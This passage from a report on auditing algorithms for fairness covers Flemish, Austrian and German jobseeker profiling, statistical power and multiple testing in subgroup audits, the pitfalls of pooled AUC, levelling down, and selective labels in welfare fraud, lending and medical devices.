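If flags were equally reliable in both groups and the model caught the same share of those who stayed out of work, Chouldechova's formula would put the rate of wrongly flagged job-finders about 2.0 times as high among people of foreign origin as among those of Belgian origin. Using a single cut-off for both groups raises that ratio, because more people in the group with higher unemployment score above it. Suppose a calibrated model's scores follow bell curves and separate job-finders from others as well in both groups as this model's did among people of Belgian origin. With a cut-off that wrongly flags 14.8% of job-finders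 of Belgian origin, it would wrongly flag about 43% of those of foreign origin, compared with the 38.9% observed.

The difference in unemployment is therefore large enough to account for the whole gap, and there is little sign that the model adds further bias. The gap can still be harmful. Discrimination by employers may cause some of the unemployment, and when the model misjudges someone who goes on to find a job, it does so because other people had trouble finding one.

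The service could equalise the false positive rates by using a stricter cut-off for people of foreign origin. On the same assumptions, it would then find about 39% of those who stay out of work, compared with 69% under the single cut-off. If flagged people get help, this correction would take help away from the migrants who most need it, but it could be worthwhile if they instead face checks on whether they are looking for work.

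Moving the cut-off for everyone also changes the ratio. When the service flags very few people, most of them are of foreign origin and the ratio is high. Flagging more people lowers the ratio, but it would reach 1 only if the service flagged everyone and so misjudged every job-finder in both groups. Choosing the model's cut-off therefore involves a trade-off, but according to Junquera and Kern, the Flemish model could match the education rule's ratio and still be more accurate.

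The effect of the switch on migrants depends on how the service treats the people it flags. For every 1,000 jobseekers of foreign origin, the published rates imply that the education rule flagged about 460, of whom 160 soon found work. The model flagged about 580, of whom 145 soon found work. It missed about 200 people who stayed out of work, compared with 325 under the rule. If the service offers help to the people it flags, the model would reach many more migrants who need it. If flags lead to monitoring instead, the service would monitor more migrants overall but slightly fewer of those who would soon find work.

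### Austria's three groups

The Austrian employment service, AMS, began piloting a system called AMAS in 2018. It sorted jobseekers into three groups, as Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, describe:

- Group A had more than a 66% chance of working at least 90 days in the next seven months. AMS planned to give them less support because they would probably manage alone.
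- Group C had less than a 25% chance of working at least 180 days in the next two years. AMS would refer them to outside providers instead of its own programmes.
- Group B was everyone else, and would get most of the support.

AMS wanted to spend its money on the people most likely to benefit. But the published version of the formula lowered the scores of women and of people from outside the EU. If such deductions put someone in group C, past disadvantage in the labour market becomes a reason to give them less help. In the Flemish system, the same low score would have moved them towards the front of the queue for help.

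A deduction can also help someone in this scheme by moving them from group A to group B. The effect of a lower score depends on where a person starts, so an auditor has to look at errors around both cut-offs.

Achterhold and colleagues tested the formula on young jobseekers in Vienna and found that it misclassified more than 30% of them. It tended to put women wrongly in the group with good prospects, which would have denied them support they needed. The deduction for women suggests the opposite error, because it gives a woman a lower score than an otherwise identical man, but the women in Vienna may have had other characteristics that raised their scores. Methods for reducing the bias mostly worked with only a modest loss of performance. The results may not apply to older jobseekers, whose longer work histories give the model more data.

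According to Kern and colleagues, the developers reported that AMAS was 80% accurate for both women and men, so an audit of accuracy alone could have missed the problem.

Austria's data protection authority banned the system, AMAS, in August 2020 because it considered that AMS had no legal basis for the profiling. After several appeals, the Federal Administrative Court ruled on 1 September 2025 that AMAS did not breach the GDPR, the EU's data protection law (Eurofound, 2025). According to PPC Land, the court did not consider the decisions automated because advisers could override the score and kept the final decision. AMS had already had to delete all the system's data in 2020, and The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool* describes the project as permanently dead. The case was about data protection and human control, so the ruling is not evidence that the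 scores were equally accurate for women and men or for migrants and Austrians.

### Germany: small choices that change who gets help

Germany relies mainly on caseworkers to profile jobseekers, but researchers have tested models on its employment records. In their 2021 study, Kern and colleagues trained four types of model on unemployment spells from 2010 to 2015 and tested them on 89,710 spells that began in 2016. The models predicted which spells would last more than a year, without using sex or nationality. About 13% of spells lasted that long.

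The best model, which combines many small decision trees, had an AUC of 0.77. When it flagged the riskiest 10% of spells, it identified 29% of the long ones, and 37% of its flags were correct. As with the HIV model, flagging nobody would have been more accurate, at 87.2% compared with 84.7%.

The researchers then compared three ways of using the same scores. An office could help the riskiest 10%, the riskiest 25%, or the middle 50%, a choice inspired by Austria's plan. The table shows how much more or less often each group would be eligible, in percentage points.

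| Comparison | Actual difference in long-term unemployment | Riskiest 10% | Riskiest 25% | Middle 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women with men | +1 | +3 | +7 | −3 |
| Non-Germans with Germans | −2 | −6 | −12 | +23 |
| Non-German men with everyone else | −5 | −8 | −17 | +25 |
| Non-German women with everyone else | +2 | −1 | 0 | +13 |

Without any change to the model, non-Germans go from 12 percentage points less likely than Germans to receive help to 23 points more likely. The gap also depends on the type of model. If the office helps the riskiest 25%, a simple logistic regression makes non-Germans one point more likely than Germans to be eligible, while a random forest makes them 13 points less likely. The logistic regression was clearly less accurate overall, with an AUC of 0.70. Retraining the best model on 2015 data alone narrowed its gap from 12 points to eight and lowered its AUC by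 less than 0.01.

*When Small Decisions Have Big Impact* (Kern, Bach and colleagues, 2024) also compared the models' errors across groups, because differences in eligibility do not show who was misjudged. The models were about as accurate for women as for jobseekers overall, but less accurate for non-Germans, and least accurate for non-German men. Among people who did become long-term unemployed, the models missed non-Germans more often when the office targeted those at high risk, and Germans more often when it targeted those at medium risk.

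The German models thus tended to underestimate migrants' need for help, while the Flemish model wrongly flagged many migrants who did not need it. The studies define both migrants and long-term unemployment differently, and in the German data non-Germans were slightly less likely than Germans to have a long spell of unemployment. This may be partly because a spell is recorded as over when someone stops dealing with the employment office, even if they have not found a job. If migrants more often give up on the office or leave the country, the model learns to treat them as successes.

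As in lending, models with similar accuracy can flag different people. Bach, Kern and colleagues (2023) found in *The impact of modeling decisions in statistical profiling* that their German models varied considerably in which jobseekers they flagged.

### Schemes in use

In Catalonia, the employment office gives jobseekers points for characteristics such as experience and skills, using weights that staff chose by judgement. Junquera and Kern found that machine learning models predicted long-term unemployment better than this scheme, and that their risk estimates were much better calibrated. They also cite a 2017 evaluation in which, in 20% of cases, caseworkers changed the group the scheme had assigned. An audit of the score alone would not show whether such changes help or hurt migrants.

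No employment office seems to have published error rates by origin for a working model in 2025 or 2026. The Flemish results describe a 2018 version and do not cover how caseworkers used the scores or whether the people they helped found work sooner. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) notes that nobody has systematically compared the benefits of these profiling tools with those of other ways to improve jobseekers' prospects.

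## When an audit's result can be trusted

The Flemish audit covered almost 289,000 jobseekers, so chance can explain very little of the gap it found. Most audits are much smaller. In the intensive-care data, one changed prediction could move a small racial group's accuracy by almost five points. An auditor therefore has to check whether chance could have produced a gap or a loss before interpreting it.

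### How many cases a group needs

Sensitivity depends only on people who have the condition, so the number of positive cases in a group matters more than the group's size. If a group has n positive cases and the model catches a share p of them, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With a sensitivity of 80%, the margin of error is 11 points either way for 50 positive cases and 3.5 points for 500. A gap between two groups is harder to measure precisely than either group's sensitivity, because it includes the error in both figures. The last column shows the smallest true gap that a standard test would detect 80% of the time.

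| Positive cases in each group | Margin of error for each group | Gap detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±11 points | 22 points |
| 500 | ±3.5 points | 7 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points | 5 points |

Bissoto and colleagues estimated their chest X-ray model's sensitivity for detecting enlarged hearts at 60%, plus or minus 6 points, on 1,164 images of Black patients. On 1,696 images of patients with a collapsed lung, the estimate was 39%, plus or minus 25 points. The second margin is wider even though the group was larger, probably because the group included far fewer enlarged hearts.

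A sample that is large enough overall can still contain very few people from some groups. In *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, a standard formula recommends at least 511 patients for a model for acute kidney injury. A random sample of that size from the available records would include about 370 White, 40 Black, 18 Hispanic and 13 Asian patients, and only some of them would have the injury.

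A before-and-after comparison needs fewer cases if the auditor runs both models on the same people. Suppose the old model catches 400 of a group's 500 positive cases and the new one catches 375. If the two figures came from two separate sets of 500 people, the five-point fall would have a margin of error of 5.2 points and could be due to chance. If both models ran on the same 500 people, and the old model alone caught 40 cases while the new model alone caught 15, the margin would be 2.9 points and the loss would be clear. Readers cannot calculate this smaller margin if the auditor publishes only the two totals.

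With enough data, an auditor will detect even gaps too small to matter. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) therefore has the auditor set a tolerance in advance. Suppose the tolerance is five points and the measured gap is 12 points. If the data rule out any gap smaller than seven points, the auditor can certify a violation. If they rule out only gaps smaller than three points, a gap exists but may be within the tolerance. The paper also offers a more sensitive test for early warnings, when missing a problem would be worse than raising a false alarm.

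### Testing many groups at once

An auditor who tests 20 separate groups at the usual 5% level has a 64% chance of flagging at least one of them even if the model works equally well for all. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. The auditor would then flag a group only if its p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no true difference) was below 0.25%.

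That rule misses many real gaps. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of flags that are false:

1. Sort the groups' p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 5% divided by the number of groups, the next with twice that, and so on.
3. Find the last p-value that is within its limit. Flag that group and every group with a smaller p-value.

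With five groups, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. If the p-values are 0.004, 0.018, 0.025, 0.20 and 0.60, the procedure flags three groups, while the Bonferroni correction flags only one.

Dividing people by several attributes at once can produce thousands of groups. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) combine three yes-or-no attributes with three gender categories, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities, which gives 2,592 groups. Many would contain almost nobody, and accuracy in a group of one person can only be 0% or 100%.

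Himmelreich and colleagues show that the verdict on a small group depends on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose a model must be at least 70% accurate for every group. An "optimist" passes it unless the data show that it falls short, while a "pessimist" fails it unless the data show that it meets the standard. In a group of 50 people, the optimist would pass a model with a measured accuracy of 65%, and the pessimist would fail one with a measured accuracy of 75%. The pessimist's rule gives developers a reason to collect more data on small groups.

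Some methods deal with small groups by multiplying each group's gap by its share of the data. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for minorities. If a model is 85% accurate overall and 15% accurate for a group that makes up 1% of the data, the 70-point gap counts as 0.7 points. If the developer collected more records from that group until it made up 20% of the data, the same gap would count as 14 points and the model would look less fair.

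Audits of combined groups can also mistake two separate biases for an intersectional one. Researchers often report an intersectional bias when a model's treatment of people with two traits is further from the norm than its treatment of people with either trait alone. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding two separate biases together can produce this result. Suppose a language model rates women three points higher on anxiety and Muslims four points higher on depression. If anxiety and depression are the two axes of a chart, a Muslim woman is five points from the starting point, further than either trait alone would put her, even though the model has no bias specific to Muslim women.

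Rahul and colleagues built 150 artificial datasets in which traits had only separate effects, and tested 738 pairs of traits in each. The usual criterion wrongly flagged an average of 66 pairs per dataset. Their method, which compares each pair's combined effect with the sum of the two separate effects and corrects for the number of tests, flagged an average of 0.09. When they added real interactions to the data, it detected 84% of them. It was less reliable on answers rounded to a questionnaire scale, where it wrongly flagged at least one pair in 20% of datasets.

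People with two disadvantaged traits may be the worst served even if the two biases only add up, so an auditor should report results for that group. Adding the separate effects of sex and age cannot explain the sleep apnea result, in which errors fell among women and among people over 60 but rose among women over 60.

Developers can make a model worse by trying to close gaps that are only noise, a problem that *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) calls "fairness overfitting". The paper proposes penalising a model only for the part of a gap that chance cannot explain, but this may leave a real gap in a small group uncorrected.

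### A stress test of an audit

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested the audit itself in *KAISEN*. They generated artificial patients for 16 prediction tasks, such as diabetes and sepsis, so they knew which gaps they had created and why. They then broke the audit's assumptions one at a time. The sizes of the gaps depend on how they built the data, so only the ways the audit failed are likely to carry over to real patients.

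For each of 15 attributes, they measured the largest gap in error rates between groups and counted the tasks in which it was statistically significant. The size of the gap predicted this count only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.56, where 1 is a perfect match. When they divided each gap by the smallest gap that the sample could reliably detect, the correlation rose to 0.78. Four of the attributes show why:

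| Attribute | Largest gap | Positive cases in smallest group | Smallest detectable gap | Tasks with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 27.4 points | 9 | 60 points | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 18.5 points | 123 | 16 points | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 11.3 points | 30 | 33 points | 0 of 16 |
| Disability | 9.5 points | 112 | 17 points | 16 of 16 |

The higher correlation is partly built in, because a significance test compares a gap with its margin of error. The result for age matters more in practice. The age gap was larger than the disability gap but never significant, because one age group had so few positive cases. An auditor who reported "no significant difference by age" would be correct, but readers might wrongly conclude that the model worked equally well at all ages. Roy and colleagues recommend publishing the smallest detectable gap next to each result. This figure is only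 a rough guide, since the disability gap was significant in every task even though it was smaller than the smallest gap listed as detectable, possibly because the tests pooled three sets of patients.

The audit also includes a diagnostic for finding a gap's cause. It gives disadvantaged patients the values typical of a better-off group on variables that might stand in for group membership, then measures how much the predictions change. With the right variables and only one cause at work, the diagnostic was correct in all 144 cases. Roy and colleagues then applied it to unrelated variables in 48 cases where the model relied on misleading ones, and it never found the real cause. In 36 of those cases the result was "no material disparity", the same as for a sound model, and in the other 12 it pointed to faulty labels. A real auditor may not know which variables to choose, which is one reason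 to search for groups by clustering, as in the chest X-ray audit.

The last test was of an alarm for drift, a change in a model's performance after it goes into use. For each batch of patients, the alarm takes the amount by which the gap exceeds its usual level, subtracts a small allowance, and adds the result to a running total. It goes off when the total passes a threshold. With the study's allowance of half a point and average threshold of 31 points, a gap that rose by five points and stayed there would set off the alarm after seven batches of 1,200 patients.

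Roy and colleagues ran the alarm on three artificial cohorts, each with all 16 tasks, and made the gap grow partway through every run. The alarm detected 40 of the 48 changes and gave 27 false alarms, all in one cohort. Seven of the eight missed changes were in another. The threshold was a fixed multiple of each run's normal variation, so it was highest for the cohort with the noisiest data, and the alarm missed the most changes there.

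A threshold that works well in one population may therefore fail in another, though three cohorts are too few to show how often. Raising the threshold from its lowest to its highest setting cut false alarms from 59 to 11 and detected changes from 41 to 38. Roy and colleagues advise setting the threshold on data from the population in which the model will be used. Corrections may also fail on new data. Amsterdam's reweighting, for example, evened out errors by nationality on past cases but not in the pilot.

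### Why a pooled AUC is not an average

A larger sample does not solve every problem. The AUC for a whole population can differ greatly from the AUC within each group, however many people the auditor tests. Suppose a model gives sick people in group A a score of 0.9 and healthy people 0.6. In group B, it gives sick people 0.5 and healthy people 0.2. Within each group every sick person outranks every healthy one, so both AUCs are 1. If the groups are equal in size and have equal rates of disease, the pooled AUC covers four equally common kinds of pair:

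| Sick person | Healthy person | Scores | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Group A | 0.9 and 0.6 | Yes |
| Group A | Group B | 0.9 and 0.2 | Yes |
| Group B | Group B | 0.5 and 0.2 | Yes |
| Group B | Group A | 0.5 and 0.6 | No |

The pooled AUC is therefore 0.75, while the average of the two groups' AUCs is 1. The mistake matters if doctors use one threshold for everyone. At 0.55, they would treat everyone in group A, sick or healthy, and nobody in group B.

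Pooling groups can reverse a comparison between two models. In *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) construct an example with three groups of equal size. One model ranks people perfectly within each group, but its ranking across groups depends almost entirely on which group a person belongs to, so its pooled AUC is only 0.67. The other has an AUC of 0.71 both within every group and overall. Switching from the first model to the second would raise the pooled AUC by 0.04 but lower the AUC within every group from 1 to 0.71.

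That example is extreme, but Movahhedrad and colleagues also found reversals in real data. They compared 35 methods of judging how likely a language model's answers are to be wrong. In 66 of the 595 pairs of methods, one method had a higher AUC on each of four sets of questions but a lower one on some mixture of them. The reversals disappeared when they adjusted each method's scores to have the same distribution in every set. In medicine, such an adjustment could discard useful information, because some groups have more disease than others.

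Cross-group AUC measures how well a model ranks people from different groups against each other. It is the probability that a sick person from one group gets a higher score than a healthy person from another. In the example with groups A and B, it is 1 for sick people in A compared with healthy people in B, and 0 for sick people in B compared with healthy people in A. Comparing the two values shows which group is at a disadvantage, but ten groups would require 90 cross-group figures, plus ten for comparisons within groups.

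Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, propose a single measure for each group, based on every pair that includes at least one of its members. They tested PREVENT, a formula for predicting heart disease, on 166,088 patients. One version of their measure is the probability that, of two people, the one who fell ill sooner had the higher score. Comparing patients only with others who had the same type of insurance gave 0.683 for public insurance and 0.787 for private. The new measure, which also includes pairs with different types of insurance, gave 0.630 and 0.816, widening the gap from 0.104 to 0.186.

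A single figure per group is simpler but doesn't show which group is at a disadvantage. In the example with groups A and B, it is 0.67 for both, because the wrongly ranked pairs count against both groups even though only sick people in B go untreated. The results can also depend on how the auditor defines the outcome. When the figure took account of how soon people fell ill, it was 0.840 for Asian patients, higher than for Black and White patients. When it only compared people who fell ill with people who did not, it was 0.710 for Asian patients, lower than for the other two groups. Wang and colleagues also warn that the estimates are very uncertain for small groups.

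### Levelling down

An audit that tracks only gaps can count a change as an improvement even if it makes everyone worse off. Tomar compared five ways of training a model, one of which made no correction for fairness, on four prediction tasks drawn from US census surveys. In 31,154 cases, a correction narrowed a race or sex gap by at least one point. In 69.9% of those cases, when Tomar checked groups defined by race and sex together, either the gap between these groups had grown by at least one point or accuracy in the worst-off group had fallen by at least half a point.

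Much of this is noise. When Tomar reran the uncorrected model with a different random seed and sample, and applied the same test to pairs of runs, the figure was 55.0%. It takes very little to fail the test, since the median combined group had about 161 people and one extra mistake lowers its accuracy by 0.6 points. The rates differed widely between corrections:

| Method | Cases in which combined groups did worse |
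|---|---|
| Separate thresholds for each group | 94.2% |
| Blending training records across racial groups or sexes | 65.4% |
| Blending training records across states and years | 36.2% |
| Reweighting training records | 29.6% |
| Uncorrected model, rerun | 55.0% |

Setting separate thresholds accounted for most of the excess over reruns. Blending records across racial groups or sexes also produced a result above the rerun figure, but not when Tomar used balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to people with and without the outcome.

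Separate thresholds lowered accuracy by 13.3 points for both the population and the worst-off combined group. Part of that loss comes from a change of aim. The uncorrected model is designed to classify as many people correctly as possible, while the threshold method is designed to do equally well for people with and without the outcome. On balanced accuracy, the losses were smaller, at 5.7 points for the population and 3.2 for the worst-off group.

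The remaining loss follows from the goal of equalized odds. Suppose that, with a false positive rate of 10%, a model can catch 80% of cases in one group but only 60% in another. No threshold can raise the second group to 80% without more false positives. The simplest way to equalize both rates is to catch only 60% in the first group. That doubles the share of its cases missed, from 20% to 40%, and helps nobody in the second. In Tomar's tests, the result was worse than levelling down only the better-served group, because accuracy fell by a similar amount in every group.

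Tomar also checked whether one combined group lost much more than the rest. The hardest-hit group typically lost 7.6 points more than the population, but reruns of the uncorrected model produced a difference of 5.6 points by chance. On balanced accuracy, the difference was slightly smaller than in the reruns. But the worst-off group changed more often than chance would explain, in 73.4% of flagged cases compared with 58.4% between reruns. An auditor who looked only at worst-group accuracy would miss that change.

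The study's rule for choosing a method requires accuracy within one point of the uncorrected model's. Threshold cases lost an average of 13.3 points, and only 256 of 15,147 (1.7%) met the rule. Combined groups did worse in 61.7% of those 256 cases (95% interval 53.5% to 70.1%), a range that includes the 55.0% found in reruns. The 94.2% figure therefore mostly describes models that an auditor following the rule would have rejected.

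Separate thresholds can reduce accuracy less if the developer limits the loss from the start. Roy and colleagues required accuracy to stay at 96% or more of its original level, and their thresholds still narrowed the gap between insurance groups in all 48 runs, from 51 to 22 points on average. They report no loss of AUC, but this is weak reassurance because AUC does not depend on the threshold. Recalibrating the scores for each group improved calibration in 33 runs but narrowed the gap in only 19, so improving one measure does not guarantee improving another.

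Levelling down also happens outside simulations. Under a legal settlement, Meta changed how it delivers certain ads to make their audiences more balanced. According to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), the change reduced disparities on the agreed measures but also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities. The settlement's measures did not prevent this drop in reach.

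An auditor can set a minimum level of performance for every group rather than require equal results, as *OxEnsemble* (2025) recommends for medicine. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) requires that no group do worse than it did under the original model. That rule still allows the gap between groups to widen, so an auditor would also need to report the gap.

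### What missing labels changed

Tomar also hid some or all of the race and sex labels from the training and correction methods to see whether this changed which method an audit would recommend. It did in 37.3% of cases, while rerunning the audit with every label available changed the recommendation in 53.8%. Missing labels therefore mattered less than an ordinary rerun, but the reruns also drew new samples of people while the tests with hidden labels kept the same ones, which may explain part of the difference.

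When Tomar hid every label, the recommendation changed in 60.2% of cases, more often than between reruns. But two of the corrections do nothing without labels, so they produce the same model as no correction, and an alphabetical rule decided which name to recommend. Counting identical models as one lowered the figure to 43.7%.

Tomar used the true group labels to measure each group's results and choose a method, so these results don't show that auditors can do without labels. A lender that has to estimate applicants' race lacks true labels for these steps too, so it may measure the gap between groups incorrectly.

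### What a difference between groups means

Pfohl and colleagues point out that even the best possible model can be less accurate for one group than for another, so a precisely measured gap does not show that a model is unfair. Suppose 5% of 40-year-olds and 40% of 60-year-olds have a disease, whichever group they belong to, and a model uses only age to predict who has it. The model makes the fewest mistakes by predicting that everyone is healthy, which is right for 95% of the younger people and 60% of the older ones. If 80% of group A and 20% of group B are 40, and the rest are 60, the model is 88% accurate for group A and 67% accurate for group B, and no model based on age alone could be more accurate for either group.

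Pfohl and colleagues suggest a second comparison in addition to the usual one. The auditor reweights the whole population to match a group's mix of ages, or of another characteristic, and compares the model's performance in that reweighted population with its performance in the group. In this example, accuracy in the population reweighted to match group B is also 67%, so age explains the whole gap. If a difference remained, the link between age and disease might differ between the groups, and a model that used group membership might predict better.

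They applied this method to racial gaps in two prediction tasks based on US census data. The model's inputs explained much of the gap in predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000. For predicting whether someone had public health insurance, the inputs generally did not explain much of the gap, and adding race improved predictions for nearly every group.

Choosing what to adjust for requires knowing how the groups came to differ. If past discrimination affected a characteristic, adjusting for that characteristic can hide the effect of using it, which is why the monitor of Upstart's lending did not adjust for credit characteristics. Reweighting also cannot distinguish a good model from a bad one. A model that guessed at random would pass, because it would be equally inaccurate at every age in both groups.

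Equal performance does not prove fairness either. In the age example, a developer could close the gap by adding random errors to group A's predictions until they were only 67% accurate. Results can also be equal because the test data are wrong. Suppose 10% of each group has a disease, and a hospital's records omit half of the healthy people in group B. About 18% of group B then appear to have the disease. A model trained on these records can look well calibrated for both groups when tested on the same records, but in use it will overestimate risk for group B. An auditor cannot detect this mistake without knowing how the hospital selected its records.

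## What carries over from dermatology to loans, taxes and benefits

Incomplete records are a bigger problem for lenders and government agencies than for hospitals, because their own decisions determine which outcomes they ever see. Besides a trustworthy outcome, an auditor has to know which group each person belongs to, which kind of error does more harm, and how to get access to the model. The fields differ on all four:

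| Field | Outcome | Group membership | More harmful error | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer | Biopsy, if a doctor ordered one | Skin type, judged by doctors, patients or annotators | Missed cancer | Researchers can run many models |
| Chest X-rays | Radiologists' reports | Hospital records | Missed disease | Researchers can run or train many models |
| Hospital risk scores | Later illness, death or cost | Hospital records | Missed need for care | Through a hospital or the maker |
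| Emergency triage by language model | A nurse's rating, or none | The auditor writes it into the case | Too low a priority | Anyone can query many models |
| Loans | Repayment, for approved loans only | Reported for US mortgages, mostly estimated elsewhere | Default for the lender, wrongful refusal for the applicant | By agreement or settlement |
| Tax audits | Errors found, for audited returns only | Estimated | Disputed | Selection rules are secret |
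| Welfare fraud | Staff judgement, mostly for investigated cases | City records of sex and nationality | Disputed | The city decides |
| Jobseekers | Whether the person found work | Official records | Depends on whether a flag brings help or checks | The employment office decides |

Employment offices seem to have the best outcome data outside medicine, since they can see whether each jobseeker finds work, flagged or not. But the help they give can change the outcome. If a flagged jobseeker finds work because of a training course, the records will show a false positive even though the flag was right.

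People in medicine also agree more about which errors matter. In the opinion article *AI without representation is just inequity at scale*, Tinco Aliaga, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out that a clinical error usually means a missed diagnosis, while an error in a welfare system can deny someone a benefit. A poor applicant also has little power to contest a decision by the state.

### How investigations create a false difference

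*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) expresses the outcome problem as

Y = Z × Y*.

Y* is the true outcome (here 1 for fraud and 0 for none), Z is 1 if someone checked and 0 if nobody did, and Y is the recorded outcome. Uninvestigated fraud looks the same in the records as no fraud.

Suppose two groups commit fraud equally often, but a welfare office investigates group A twice as often as group B. It chooses people at random within each group and detects every fraud among the people it investigates.

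| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People receiving benefits | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| People committing fraud | 500 | 500 |
| People investigated | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Frauds found | 100 | 50 |
| Frauds found, as a share of the group | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Frauds found, as a share of investigations | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Group A appears to commit twice as much fraud as group B. A model that gave everyone in group A a risk of 1% and everyone in group B a risk of 0.5% would look perfectly calibrated on these records. If the office then divided its next 3,000 investigations in proportion to the fraud it had found, it would again investigate 2,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B, and the false difference would last indefinitely.

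The last row of the table gives the right answer, but only because the office chose people at random. Real investigators start with the most suspicious files. If the first 1,000 files in each group contain 180 frauds and the next 1,000 contain 80, the office would find 260 frauds in 2,000 investigations of group A and 180 in 1,000 investigations of group B. Group A would still look worse as a share of the group (2.6% against 1.8%), while group B would look worse as a share of investigations (18% against 13%). Both comparisons are wrong, since the true rate is 5% in each group.

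Child protection agencies have the same difficulty. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) gives the example of a child maltreatment hotline, where the agency learns the outcome only if a call screener decides to take the case further.

Medical labels are selective too. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems*, a review of medical imaging in the United States, cites several studies in which minority patients were less likely to receive diagnostic scans. If doctors also biopsy fewer suspicious spots on dark skin, a collection of biopsied lesions will omit some of the cancers that doctors find hardest to recognise. However, an untreated cancer is usually found eventually, while benefit fraud may never be detected.

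*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but are hidden from outcomes that never occur. A false tax return is false whether or not anyone audits it, so the tax agency can still check it later. A refused loan applicant has no repayment record to uncover, and whether they would have repaid depends partly on the interest rate they would have been charged.

The paper also warns against measuring fairness only among people who were accepted. Even if 90% of a lender's borrowers in each group repay, the lender could still be refusing many reliable applicants from one group.

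### Recovering the missing outcomes

The most dependable remedy is to check some people at random, as the IRS does. People can have different chances of selection, as long as each chance is known and above zero. For example, the welfare office could investigate the 1,000 most suspicious people in group B and a random one in 50 of the other 9,000. If it found 180 frauds among the 1,000 and six in the random sample, it would count each of the six as 50, for an estimated total of 480. That is close to the true 500, but one more case in the random sample would have raised the estimate to 530.

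Random checks are expensive at the scale an audit needs. A fairly precise estimate of sensitivity requires 500 fraud cases per group. With fraud at 5%, finding them would take about 10,000 random investigations per group, mostly of people who had done nothing wrong. For a similar check, a lender would have to make loans it expected to lose money on.

The method also assumes that the check is equally accurate for every group. If one group answers letters less often, and the agency counts a missing reply as an error, even a random sample will overstate that group's errors.

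Blattner and Nelson checked whether refused mortgage applicants repaid their credit cards and car loans, which avoided the need for new loans. This assumes that the link between default on those debts and default on a mortgage is the same in each group. If people in one group are more likely to miss a card payment so they can pay for housing, their card records will make them look like worse mortgage risks than they are. The method also leaves out anyone with no other loan, and those people are especially likely to have a thin credit file. A hospital can use a similar method by following patients whose spots were not biopsied and recording later cancer diagnoses.

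Auditors can also use differences in leniency between decision-makers. Suppose a lender assigns applications to loan officers at random. Lenient officers approve 80 of every 100 applicants, and eight of those 80 default. Strict officers approve 60 of every 100, and three of those 60 default. The extra 20 loans led to five extra defaults, so about 25% of these borderline applicants default. If the same calculation gave 10% for another group, the strict officers would be holding that group to a higher standard.

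*The Selective Labels Problem* uses such differences to compare a model with the people it might replace. In this example, the model would rank the 80 applicants whom the lenient officers approved and reject the 20 with the highest predicted risk. If two of the remaining 60 defaulted, the model would have done better than the strict officers, who also approved 60 and had three defaults. With enough applications, an auditor could repeat the comparison within each group to see whether an average gain came with a loss for one of them.

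These calculations fail if managers send difficult applications to particular officers, or if officers affect repayment in other ways, such as by offering different interest rates. The calculation for borderline applicants also assumes that lenient officers would approve everyone the strict ones would, so that the 20 extra loans are added to the same 60. Neither calculation covers the 20 applicants whom even the lenient officers refuse.

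A cheaper alternative is to predict the missing outcomes from people with similar records. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) uses this approach in a credit-scoring audit that examines how groups fare across all the models that perform about equally well overall. The audit assumes that, among applicants with the same recorded features, the lender's decision is unrelated to whether they would repay. This is reasonable if a computer made every past decision using only those features, but much less so if loan officers met the applicants, because they may have refused some for good reasons they never wrote down.

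### What makers of medical devices disclose

Medicine has better outcome data than lending, but the makers of approved devices publish little of what an auditor needs. No study seems to give one reliable figure for the share of US-approved AI devices with results by race or age, and the available counts measure different things:

| Devices or studies | By age | By race or ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
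| 691 devices cleared by 2023 | 5% assessed bias by age | Not available |
| 903 devices listed by August 2024 | 13% gave some information on age groups | Not counted |
| 168 devices authorised in 2024 | Not available | 15.5% reported participants' race |
| 545 published studies of radiology products | 12% gave results | 2% gave results |

The first row comes from *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which examined devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The second is based on *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025), which found that only 505 of 903 devices reported a clinical study and 117 of those gave information on age groups. Some of the 117 may have reported only how many patients of each age took part, so the share of all 903 devices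 with results by age could be lower than 13%.

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 15.5% of device summaries described the race of study participants. At most that share could have included results by race, and the true share was probably much lower, because a maker can report that 10% of participants were Black without reporting how well the device worked for them.

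The last row comes from *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 545 studies of 252 products on sale in the United States or Europe. Only nine of the studies gave results by race. Newer studies were not significantly more likely than older ones to give results for any demographic group.

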